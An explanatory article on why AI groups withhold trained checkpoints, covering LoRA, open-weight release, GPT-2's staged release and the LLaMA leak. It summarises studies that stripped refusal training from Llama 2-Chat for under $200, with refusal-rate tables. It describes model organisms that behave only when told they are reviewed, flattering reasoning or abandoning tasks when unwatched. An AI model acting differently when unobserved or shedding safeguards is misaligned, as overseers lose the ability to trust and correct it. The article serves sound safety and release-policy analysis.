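# Why AI research groups withhold trained model checkpoints, and what withholding does and does not prevent

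## Checkpoints, base models and what a study can leave unpublished

Withholding a model checkpoint means publishing research about a trained AI model while keeping the model's file of trained numbers private. Research groups usually do this because they worry about what other people would do with the model. The choice comes up often in AI safety research, because safety researchers sometimes deliberately build models that behave badly. How much protection withholding provides depends on how people make, copy and alter models.

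### What is in the file

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and predicts what text should come next. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes them as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights automatically and repeatedly until the model performs better.

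A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and a long training run can produce many. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups that published checkpoints from throughout training so that others could study how a model changes as it learns. The research group EleutherAI released 154 for each of its 16 Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI released more than 500 from the training of its first OLMo models. A checkpoint is an ordinary file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two that would each fit on a cheap memory stick: one of 60.8 GiB, for a model with about 117 billion weights, and one of 12.8 GiB, for a model with about 21 billion.

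Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, uses the most computing and teaches the model to predict enormous quantities of text. For gpt-oss-120b, the text contained trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the training run used 2.1 million hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI. In post-training, OpenAI then taught the model to reason in steps, use tools such as a web browser, and decline a range of requests, including those for illicit advice. Teaching a model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. It changes the weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same file as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who can change the weights can change that tendency too.

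Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. The starting model is called the base model, even if it has already been trained to chat and refuse requests. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging models, compressing one, or training a new model on an older one's outputs. Safety researchers also work with two unusual kinds of model. A helpful-only model complies with requests of all kinds because its developers either didn't train it to refuse or removed its refusals. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it.

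### Why nobody can take a release back

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People loosely call these models "open source", though Bengio and colleagues point out that most of their developers withhold the training code and data. With a hosted model, by contrast, the weights stay on the company's machines, and users send requests and get answers over the internet.

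A developer controls a hosted model day to day through that traffic. The company can log and screen requests, block a user, or swap in a repaired version overnight. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware, so the developer has no traffic to inspect.

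*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. Three of them are also reasons people want open weights, namely wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run a model locally. The other two limit the developer's control. The developer cannot rescind access, and cannot monitor or moderate use.

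Rescinding a release fails because people who have already downloaded the model can keep their copies and pass them on, even if the developer takes down its download page and asks other sites to do the same. A developer can lose control of the copies even when it restricts the release. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved one by one. As Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recount in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the weights leaked a week later and have been on the public internet since.

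Developers also can't enforce repairs or filters once people have their own copies of a model. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a patched version, but nobody has to install it, and someone exploiting the flaw is the least likely to. A filter is a separate piece of software that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, so anyone running their own copy can leave it out. Seger and colleagues found that deleting a single line of code removed the filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

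Some control remains after a model's weights are released. Hosting sites can remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual bad actors, though not to motivated ones. Some users run open-weight models through commercial services such as Amazon Bedrock, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer could arrange some monitoring with those services. Hardware can also be an obstacle. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model, needs at least eight H100 chips, worth about $200,000, though people can rent them instead. Hardware is barely an obstacle for small models such as gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

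None of this recalls copies that others have already downloaded. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them afterwards. A group that is unsure about a checkpoint therefore keeps both options open by waiting, though waiting may have other drawbacks.

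### A fine-tuned model is a base plus a difference

Fine-tuning adjusts a base model's weights, so the new weights are the old ones plus a change. In full fine-tuning, where every weight may change, this change contains as many numbers as the model itself. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suspected that the useful part of the change was far simpler than its size suggests. Their method, low-rank adaptation, trains only a compact version of the change. This compact version is called an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be stored separately from the base model.

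For one layer of the network, the formula is

h = Wx + BAx

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the layer, h is the list that comes out, and W is the base model's matrix (its table of weights) for that layer. Without an adapter, the layer would compute only Wx. Training adjusts two new, thin matrices, B and A, and leaves W frozen. B starts as all zeros, so BAx is zero at first and the model behaves exactly like its base. As training goes on, the product BA becomes a correction to W.

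If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers. With a rank of 16, which is the narrow dimension of the two thin matrices, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule, which is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs for the thin matrices, and inputs times outputs for W. The product BA is as large as W and can alter every entry in it, but it cannot alter them independently, and this restriction makes the file so small.

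Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. A user still needs the 350 GB base model to run any adapted version. But a hundred adapted versions take up about 354 GB in all, including the base, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

Surprisingly, the restriction did not lower average scores in their tests. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights, averaged 86.4, and an adapter with 0.3 million weights averaged 87.2. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the averages were 91.1 and 91.3. These tasks are fairly narrow, so the results don't show that a tiny adapter can hold every change someone might want to make, but one is evidently enough for many purposes.

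An adapter's owner can also add BA to W and save the result as a normal full-size checkpoint. Conversely, anyone who has the full fine-tuned weights and the base can subtract the base to get the difference. So when the base is public, publishing the full checkpoint discloses practically the same thing as publishing the adapter, and a group that withholds a model fine-tuned from that base is withholding only the difference.

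### The parts a study can publish separately

A study produces more than a checkpoint, and its authors can publish or withhold each of the following separately.

- The full weights. With these an outsider can run the model, fine-tune it further and examine its internals. Running it takes some inference code (the program that feeds inputs through the weights), which Seger and colleagues say developers can easily write for themselves. The weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training, and they do not reveal what was in the training data.

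- The adapter. Together with the base model it gives everything the full weights give. If the base is private, the adapter is close to useless. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people now publish growing numbers of adapters on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

- The training data. For a fine-tuned model this is the smaller, specialised set. It shows outsiders how the model came by its behaviour, and it also lets them train a base model of their own on the same examples.

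- The code and settings. These spare an outsider much trial and error. Meta at first released LLaMA's code without open access to its weights, and Seger and colleagues observe that anyone with enough data and computing could have trained the model from there. The new weights might differ from Meta's and still perform as well or better.

- The model's outputs, such as transcripts or sample answers. Readers can check the authors' claims against them. They can also train on them: in distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its outputs to train other models, which suggests that the company took this route seriously.

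- Hosted access. An outsider can put questions to the model, through a chat page or through an API (an interface by which other people's programs send it requests), while the group keeps the weights. Some APIs even allow fine-tuning, and the host can then inspect the data that users submit. Outsiders pay for this in dependence on the host, since, as Solaiman and colleagues warn, the model behind an API can change without notice.

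- The paper. At the least, it tells readers that the thing can be done. Usually it also describes the method, sometimes closely enough for a competent reader to repeat it.

A model's recipe is the data, code, settings and know-how needed to train it again. Releasing the checkpoint and publishing the recipe are separate decisions, so a group that withholds the checkpoint can still publish much of the recipe with the paper.

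OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. Before the release, it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as it could in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might get from the model. It then published the ordinary weights, a description of the tests, and the scores, but did not release the adversarially fine-tuned versions.

### Trained from scratch, or from a public base

Other people can do harm with the group's own checkpoint, which is direct misuse, or with a copy that someone else trains after learning of the work, which is misuse via replication. Withholding the checkpoint prevents direct misuse for as long as the file stays secure. Its effect on replication depends on where the model came from.

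If the group trained the model from scratch, the checkpoint contains the results of all the training, and an outsider with the paper and the complete code still has to pay for pre-training. Seger and colleagues estimated that training Llama-2-70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while the chips to run it rent for about $4 an hour. They put the computing cost of training a 2023 frontier model at $10 million to $100 million. Withholding a model trained from scratch, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-2 in 2019, denies people something that most of them could not make. But training gets cheaper over time. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally capable model was in theory available for $450,000.

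If the group fine-tuned a public base model, outsiders already have the result of pretraining, which is the expensive stage. They lack only the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, so withholding the checkpoint hinders them only to the extent that those changes are hard to reproduce.

The two situations differ in what an outsider can access and what it would cost to reproduce the model. A model fine-tuned from a private base belongs with the models trained from scratch, because an outsider has neither the base nor the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Training a very small model from scratch may cost less than repeating an elaborate fine-tune of a large one.

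How much harm withholding could prevent also depends on the model's origin. Withholding can prevent at most the release's marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. Nearly everything a frontier model trained from scratch can do may be new to the public, but a fine-tune of a public base can offer only what the fine-tuning added, and even that is new only if no other derivative of the base already offers it.

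## The reasons research groups give for withholding

Research groups often explain why they withheld a checkpoint in a sentence or two near the end of a paper. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) gives one of the clearest explanations. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat, then a leading family of open-weight chat models, until it almost never refused harmful requests. They wanted to warn developers that refusal training does little to prevent misuse once anyone can download the weights. But they had now made the kind of model they were warning about, and they had to decide how much of the work to publish.

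### Two risks and two precautions

Lermen and colleagues divided the risk into direct misuse and misuse via replication. They kept the weights private to guard against direct misuse, and followed standard security practices to make them harder to steal. They also withheld the training data and the exact method to guard against misuse via replication.

Guarding a checkpoint doesn't replace withholding the training instructions, because anyone who has the instructions and the data can train a new one. Withholding the instructions also doesn't protect against a leak, since a stolen checkpoint can be used without them.

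The three researchers explained their decision in more detail when they first announced the work. They said they had not shared the weights with anyone outside the group, even privately. They also conceded that the harm from a leak would depend on which comparable models were public. Other developers had already released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any request. In the researchers' own tests, these public models refused slightly more often than the private ones but still complied with the large majority of harmful prompts. Partly for that reason and partly because of their precautions, the researchers judged the risk of direct misuse to be low. Their 2024 revision of the paper still describes both precautions but omits the concession about public models.

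A group that concedes its checkpoint would add little risk also weakens its case for withholding, because withholding can prevent only that added risk. It can still reasonably withhold the checkpoint, since its estimate may be wrong and it can't undo a release, but it can't claim to have prevented much harm.

The risk that others would replicate the work and misuse it presented a harder choice, because the researchers wanted readers to believe the result. They reasoned that they could make their point with only the basic concept, the cost and the results. They acknowledged that even this much might inspire others to try. The paper still shows that the method works and is cheap, and its title names the general technique. Two other groups had reported similar results on the smaller Llama 2-Chat models. So the researchers kept only the details secret, and the value of doing so depends on how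 hard it is for a competent stranger to work them out.

### What the withheld models could do

The study covered Llama 2-Chat in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The researchers measured refusals using AdvBench, an existing list of 520 harmful instructions, and RefusalBench, a list of 783 harmful questions they wrote with GPT-4's help. RefusalBench covers seven categories of misuse, such as hacking and harassment.

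On RefusalBench, Meta's 70B model refused 744 of the 783 questions (95%) before fine-tuning and 5 (0.6%) after. On AdvBench, it refused almost all of the 520 prompts before fine-tuning and 5 after. The fine-tuning used one GPU (the type of chip used to train and run these models) and cost less than $200.

After fine-tuning, the model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. These results suggest that removing the refusals did no noticeable damage to the model's general ability, though the differences are too small to show an improvement.

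Refusal counts are a rough measure. The researchers detected refusals mostly by searching for stock phrases. Their first published RefusalBench counts for the same two models were 618 and 3. For the revised version, a person also read the fine-tuned model's answers, and the researchers added the refusals the search had missed. A low refusal rate doesn't show whether an answer would help anyone do harm. In the revision, Lermen and colleagues describe the misuse risk from models of the time as limited, and base their warning on what later models might be able to do.

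A companion study, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), examined more directly what a withheld model would add. It removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 13B and compared the resulting model, also called BadLlama, with WizardLM-uncensored, the top-ranked "uncensored" model derived from Llama 2 13B on Hugging Face's leaderboard. WizardLM-uncensored's developers had trained it without guardrails and put the weights online.

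The researchers gave each model up to three attempts at every AdvBench instruction. The percentages are the share of instructions that the model still refused.

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (Meta's original) | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored (public) | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama (withheld) | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

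BadLlama was clearly more compliant than WizardLM-uncensored, the other altered model, but a user who tried WizardLM-uncensored three times met no more refusals than a user who tried BadLlama once. By this measure, withholding BadLlama only kept users from a model somewhat more convenient than one already on the internet.

But Gade and colleagues point out that AdvBench is a weak test. It barely covers large-scale harms such as biological weapons, and 24 of its 520 instructions are variations on a single request about bombs. They therefore also used RefusalBench, and hired three contractors to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60% to 80% of the instructions, depending on the category. BadLlama followed about 99.5% in most categories and 90% in the hate speech category.

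One evaluator also scored how useful the answers were, rating WizardLM-uncensored's as moderately helpful in each category and BadLlama's as between moderately and very helpful. BadLlama, the private model, was therefore better by a larger margin than the AdvBench figures show. How much that margin matters depends on whether moderately helpful answers already give a bad actor what he wants, which neither benchmark measures.

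BadLlama performed about as well as Meta's original model on eight general benchmarks, slightly worse on most and slightly better on one. Gade and colleagues said they withheld the weights, the training data and the method because other people might misuse them.

Gade and colleagues compare the cost of training BadLlama with the cost of Meta's pretraining for the 13B model. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, Meta's 368,640 GPU-hours come to $552,960, while BadLlama cost less than $200, or less than 0.04% as much. Meta had also put a lot of work into teaching the model to refuse, hiring more than 350 people for just one of the three stages. The $200 leaves out the researchers' time, so the full cost to an imitator would be higher. Even so, the low cost that Gade and colleagues used to criticise Meta's release also limits what their own secrecy could achieve, since anyone with the know-how could make a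 similar model for about the same money.

### What NeurIPS asks authors

By 2026, many AI researchers had to address the release of risky models in their papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, requires a checklist at the end of every submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes it as a series of yes/no questions on reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. Researchers can also answer N/A, and they add a short justification for each answer.

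In the eleventh question, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS tells authors in its guidance to release such models with controls, such as usage rules that users must accept or safety filters. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics contains much the same advice.

Other conferences have adopted similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language technology, suggests "gated release of models" as one way to reduce risk. Under gated release, the host decides who may download a model. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers publish authors' completed checklists with accepted papers, starting with the 2025 EMNLP conference.

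The NeurIPS question about safeguards against misuse suits authors who are releasing a model better than authors who are withholding one. NeurIPS defines N/A as meaning that the paper poses no such risks, but authors who have built a risky model and kept it private also tend to choose N/A, since they have no release to safeguard. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that nobody outside the group can use, so the justification underneath has to make the difference clear.

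The same checklist also gives authors a reason to disclose. In its fourth question, NeurIPS asks whether the paper contains enough information for others to reproduce its main results. If the paper's contribution is a new model, the guidance calls for either access to the model or a way to rebuild it, such as an open dataset or construction instructions. Authors who withhold the weights are therefore likely to offer a way to rebuild them. NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer on open data and code, and in hard cases it lets authors propose their own arrangement. But authors who withheld as much as Lermen and colleagues did would have to justify it, while those who withhold only the checkpoint can satisfy both questions.

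### Three answers from 2026

Three papers from 2026 answered N/A to the safeguards question and withheld their fine-tuned models, but explained how to make them. Three papers are too few to show what the whole field does, but their differing reasons are useful to compare.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give the reason closest to those from 2023. They state that models with a high risk of misuse "have not been and will not be publicly released". They do supply their datasets with the paper because they consider them too narrow to pose a high risk.

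One study tests a way of auditing models for hidden flaws, which requires models with known flaws. The researchers built five of these, called model organisms, from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Each organism behaves well when its instructions mention that someone will review its answers, and misbehaves when they say that nobody will. For example, one flatters bad reasoning and another abandons long tasks partway through. The appendix gives the base model, the training settings and the number of examples, about 7,200 per organism. Each training run took about 125 minutes on a single H100.

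Keeping the weights of these five models private prevents direct misuse, but anyone with the supplementary files and a couple of hours on a rented chip can still replicate the models. Kane and colleagues don't say which of their models they consider high-risk. If they mean others in the study, the arrangement makes sense, because an 8-billion-weight model that stops early is of little use to a criminal. If they mean these five, they have withheld the models but released what others need to recreate them.

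There is also some reason to doubt that a dataset is safe because it is narrow. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, study a known effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models to write insecure code and then asked them general questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the behaviour developers intend. The score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 93.1 to 61.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

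This result means that a dataset's subject matter is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. It doesn't show that the datasets from Kane and colleagues are dangerous, because a badly behaved model isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. Authors who rely on a dataset's narrowness would make a stronger case if they reported how a model trained on it behaves outside that subject.

Costa and Vicente also kept their own fine-tuned models private. In their checklist they explain only that they used the models for evaluation and did not release them "as deployable assets", and they mention no danger. They published their code and training settings. They did not republish the harmful training data but direct readers to the researchers who first released it.

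Whether outsiders can repeat the training depends on the base model. Anyone can download Qwen3-235B and repeat it. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI holds the resulting weights and the two authors had no file to release. Outsiders can repeat that part of the study only if OpenAI keeps offering the base models and accepts the training data, so the authors' choice about disclosure makes little difference to replication.

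The third paper describes a checkpoint that would be hard to misuse. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tune models so that developers can better forecast the models' worst failures from a limited number of tests. In the main language experiment, the model is told never to reveal a password it knows, and the training makes it less likely to leak the password under attack. They withhold the adapters and the attack strings they used to provoke leaks, but release the code and configurations, which they call "sufficient to regenerate them".

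The group doesn't present withholding the adapters as protection against misuse. They say the training reduces unwanted outputs and adds no new capabilities. An outsider can train one of the adapters from the main experiment in 8 to 24 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, so withholding them delays honest researchers a little and protects nobody in particular. The real restriction in this study comes from the hosts of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of the experiments use its toxic prompts, and researchers now need the hosts' approval to download that part of the dataset.

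Lermen and colleagues also withheld their data and exact method, which none of the three papers does. This is probably because the models differ. The 2023 researchers set out to build models that would help with any harmful request, whereas most of the 2026 models have flaws that would annoy or mislead their own users. The checklist's pressure towards reproducibility may also have played a part. Withheld models are therefore not enough to show that a group's work is hard to copy, since that also depends on what the group published with it.

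### Reasons other than misuse

Some groups withhold a checkpoint because they lack the right to publish it. The best-documented case is Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford University researchers made in March 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B. Meta was then restricting LLaMA to approved researchers. The team released its training recipe and all 52,000 training examples in its announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), and said it intended to release the weights later. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team would publish the weights if LLaMA's creators gave permission.

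Concern about misuse can't have been the main obstacle to releasing Alpaca's weights, because a group worried about replication would have kept most of its methods and data private. The team warned that it had not yet trained Alpaca to be safe, but it opened a public demo and published everything needed to build a copy. Willison (2023), a software developer who wrote about the release that day, quotes the team's estimate that reproducing the model would cost less than $600.

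According to the European Open Source AI Index, which records how open various models are, the Stanford team eventually published Alpaca's weights as a "diff", the difference between its weights and LLaMA's. This let the team share its own contribution without distributing Meta's, because the diff works only with a copy of LLaMA. LLaMA had already leaked, so this requirement restricted access less in practice than in theory.

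Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold checkpoints, even when they expect no misuse. Suppose a company trains a flaw into its commercial model for a safety study. The resulting checkpoint is the commercial model plus a small change, so publishing it would give away most of what the company sells. A buyer's rival could download the checkpoint and train the flaw out. Publishing only the adapter would protect the product, but outsiders couldn't run it without the base model.

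Groups seldom state commercial motives or the remaining reasons in their papers, so the evidence for them comes more from the groups' incentives than from documented decisions.

Some groups withhold checkpoints to protect private training data. Language models can memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them, so a group that fine-tunes a model on medical records or private messages may publish parts of that data when it publishes the weights. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics calls for stronger protection of sensitive data, such as biometric and medical data. Withholding works rather well for this purpose, because the records aren't public and a stranger with the same base model can't repeat the training without them.

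The base model can also create legal risk. The European Open Source AI Index lists the copyright status of the original LLaMA weights as unclear and notes that Meta never disclosed the pretraining data. A university that redistributes weights derived from such a model takes on some of that uncertainty, which its lawyers may prefer to avoid.

A group can have a sound selfish reason to withhold a checkpoint even when releasing it would add almost no risk, because the release could damage the group's reputation. If somebody used the model to harass people, newspapers would name the group, even if the harasser could have used a dozen other models.

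Outsiders can rarely tell which motive decided the matter, and citing a risk of misuse makes a group look better than citing its lawyers' objections. Whether the group releases its data and code offers a clue. Lermen and colleagues withheld both the checkpoint and the means of making another, as one would expect if they were worried about misuse, while the Stanford team withheld only what belonged partly to Meta. The clue isn't decisive, because Kane and colleagues cited misuse but still supplied their datasets.

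## Withholding a model trained from scratch

Withholding a checkpoint is most effective when a group has trained the model from scratch and nobody else has one as capable, because an outsider would have to pay to repeat the pretraining.

Even when a model is trained from scratch, withholding it only delays public access to its capabilities until another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model or someone leaks the original, whichever comes first. If rivals would need two years to match the model but its weights leak after a week, the delay is one week.

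How much the delay helps also depends on what people do with the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI hoped delaying GPT-2, the best-documented case, would allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more in fairly natural English, though it often took a few tries and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing.

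OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a much smaller version of the model with 124 million weights, which it first reported as 117 million.

OpenAI also disclosed much of how it made GPT-2. It explained that the model was a direct scale-up of its previous one, with more than ten times the weights and more than ten times the data. It said it had picked the 8 million web pages in the dataset by following links from Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of users' approval. A competent group therefore knew roughly what to do, and mainly lacked the computing power and the collected data.

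OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It claimed only that withholding would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and watching what happened after each. It released a version with 355 million weights, partly because it judged that many others could already train something as capable, so withholding it would achieve little. It shared the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. To help people detect machine-written text, it also published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each model and setting.

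In August OpenAI released a version with 774 million weights. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion weights, over five times the size of the original. Yet OpenAI knew of no public release of a model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face had decided against releasing the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model that wrote news articles. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator with 345 million weights, saying this matched what was already public.

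By August several groups had paid to train a full-size GPT-2, so the cost of training no longer kept one off the internet. The delay continued because those groups chose to go along with OpenAI, and any one of them could have ended it by releasing its model.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). It acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

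| Release | Weights | Share of the full model | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey in which OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate text from each version.

### What the nine months achieved

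OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's partners had shown that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In an earlier Cornell experiment, a person picked out the better GPT-2 articles, and 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Detection was also unreliable. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a usable system would need 99.9% or more.

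It is hard to tell from this whether withholding prevented any harm. For most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse is mainly evidence about those. It is consistent both with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous and with the delay having worked. The credibility scores favour the first explanation, at least for the last stage. Going from 355 million to 774 million weights raised the score by 0.65, while going from 774 million to the full model raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason to release the full model. By the same measure, the version released in August already had most of the full model's persuasiveness, so withholding the full model for three more months protected little.

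The policy set off a debate among researchers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), though some still recommend staged release. OpenAI maintained, as it had from the start, that withholding was worthwhile even if other groups could build the same model, because fewer could do so in the first months and those months were useful. The evidence partly supports this. So few groups could replicate GPT-2 that OpenAI was able to talk to several of them, and some adopted its policy.

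A second objection is that GPT-2 didn't warrant the alarm. OpenAI's best reply is that it expected the problems of large models to grow and wanted the field to practise before a truly dangerous model appeared. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its August report that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating. Preparing for later models is a reasonable defence, but relying on it means conceding that nobody can point to a harm that withholding GPT-2 prevented.

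*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that when the developer chooses who gets early access, the people checking the model may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access instead. OpenAI did publish its partners' unwelcome findings, including the propaganda results, but outsiders had to trust the company to do so.

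### How LLaMA's weights got out

When a group gives weights to trusted outsiders, the length of the delay depends on the least careful of them. Meta approved LLaMA's recipients case by case, and they could be researchers, government officials or members of civil society, but the weights still leaked in early 2023. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies then spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link there.

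VICE said Meta's model was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

That June, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving access through an API instead. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, reproduces the letter.

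The number of recipients matters a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred. Better vetting lowers the 1%, but a long list of recipients can easily undo the gain. OpenAI was more sparing with the full GPT-2. In August 2019 it named four research organisations that were studying the unreleased model, and it had drawn up a legal agreement for such sharing.

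Someone who leaks a model may not intend any harm. Many hobbyists wanted LLaMA just to run it at home, and 4chan users soon claimed to have done so.

Leaks also tend to come too early for the delay to be useful. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the service launched. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

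### How long a lead lasts in 2026

If the weights don't leak, the delay depends on how soon somebody releases an equally good open-weight model. Several organisations now measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best models of any kind since January. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. Epoch counted the days since that date as the lag, then averaged the daily lags.

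The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

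Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, which is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But the uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the two may well count as level under the generous rule.

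Epoch gives two reasons its own figure may be too low. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private ones may overstate it when testers run open models through outside hosts that serve them badly. The second is that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

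Epoch counts the four months from when a company offers a closed model to the public. A group that keeps its model entirely secret also keeps any lead it had before that point, and it gives competitors no outputs to train on. The four-month figure is therefore a better estimate of the delay from withholding the weights of a model people can already use than of the delay from keeping a model secret.

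### One skill can lag more or less than the average

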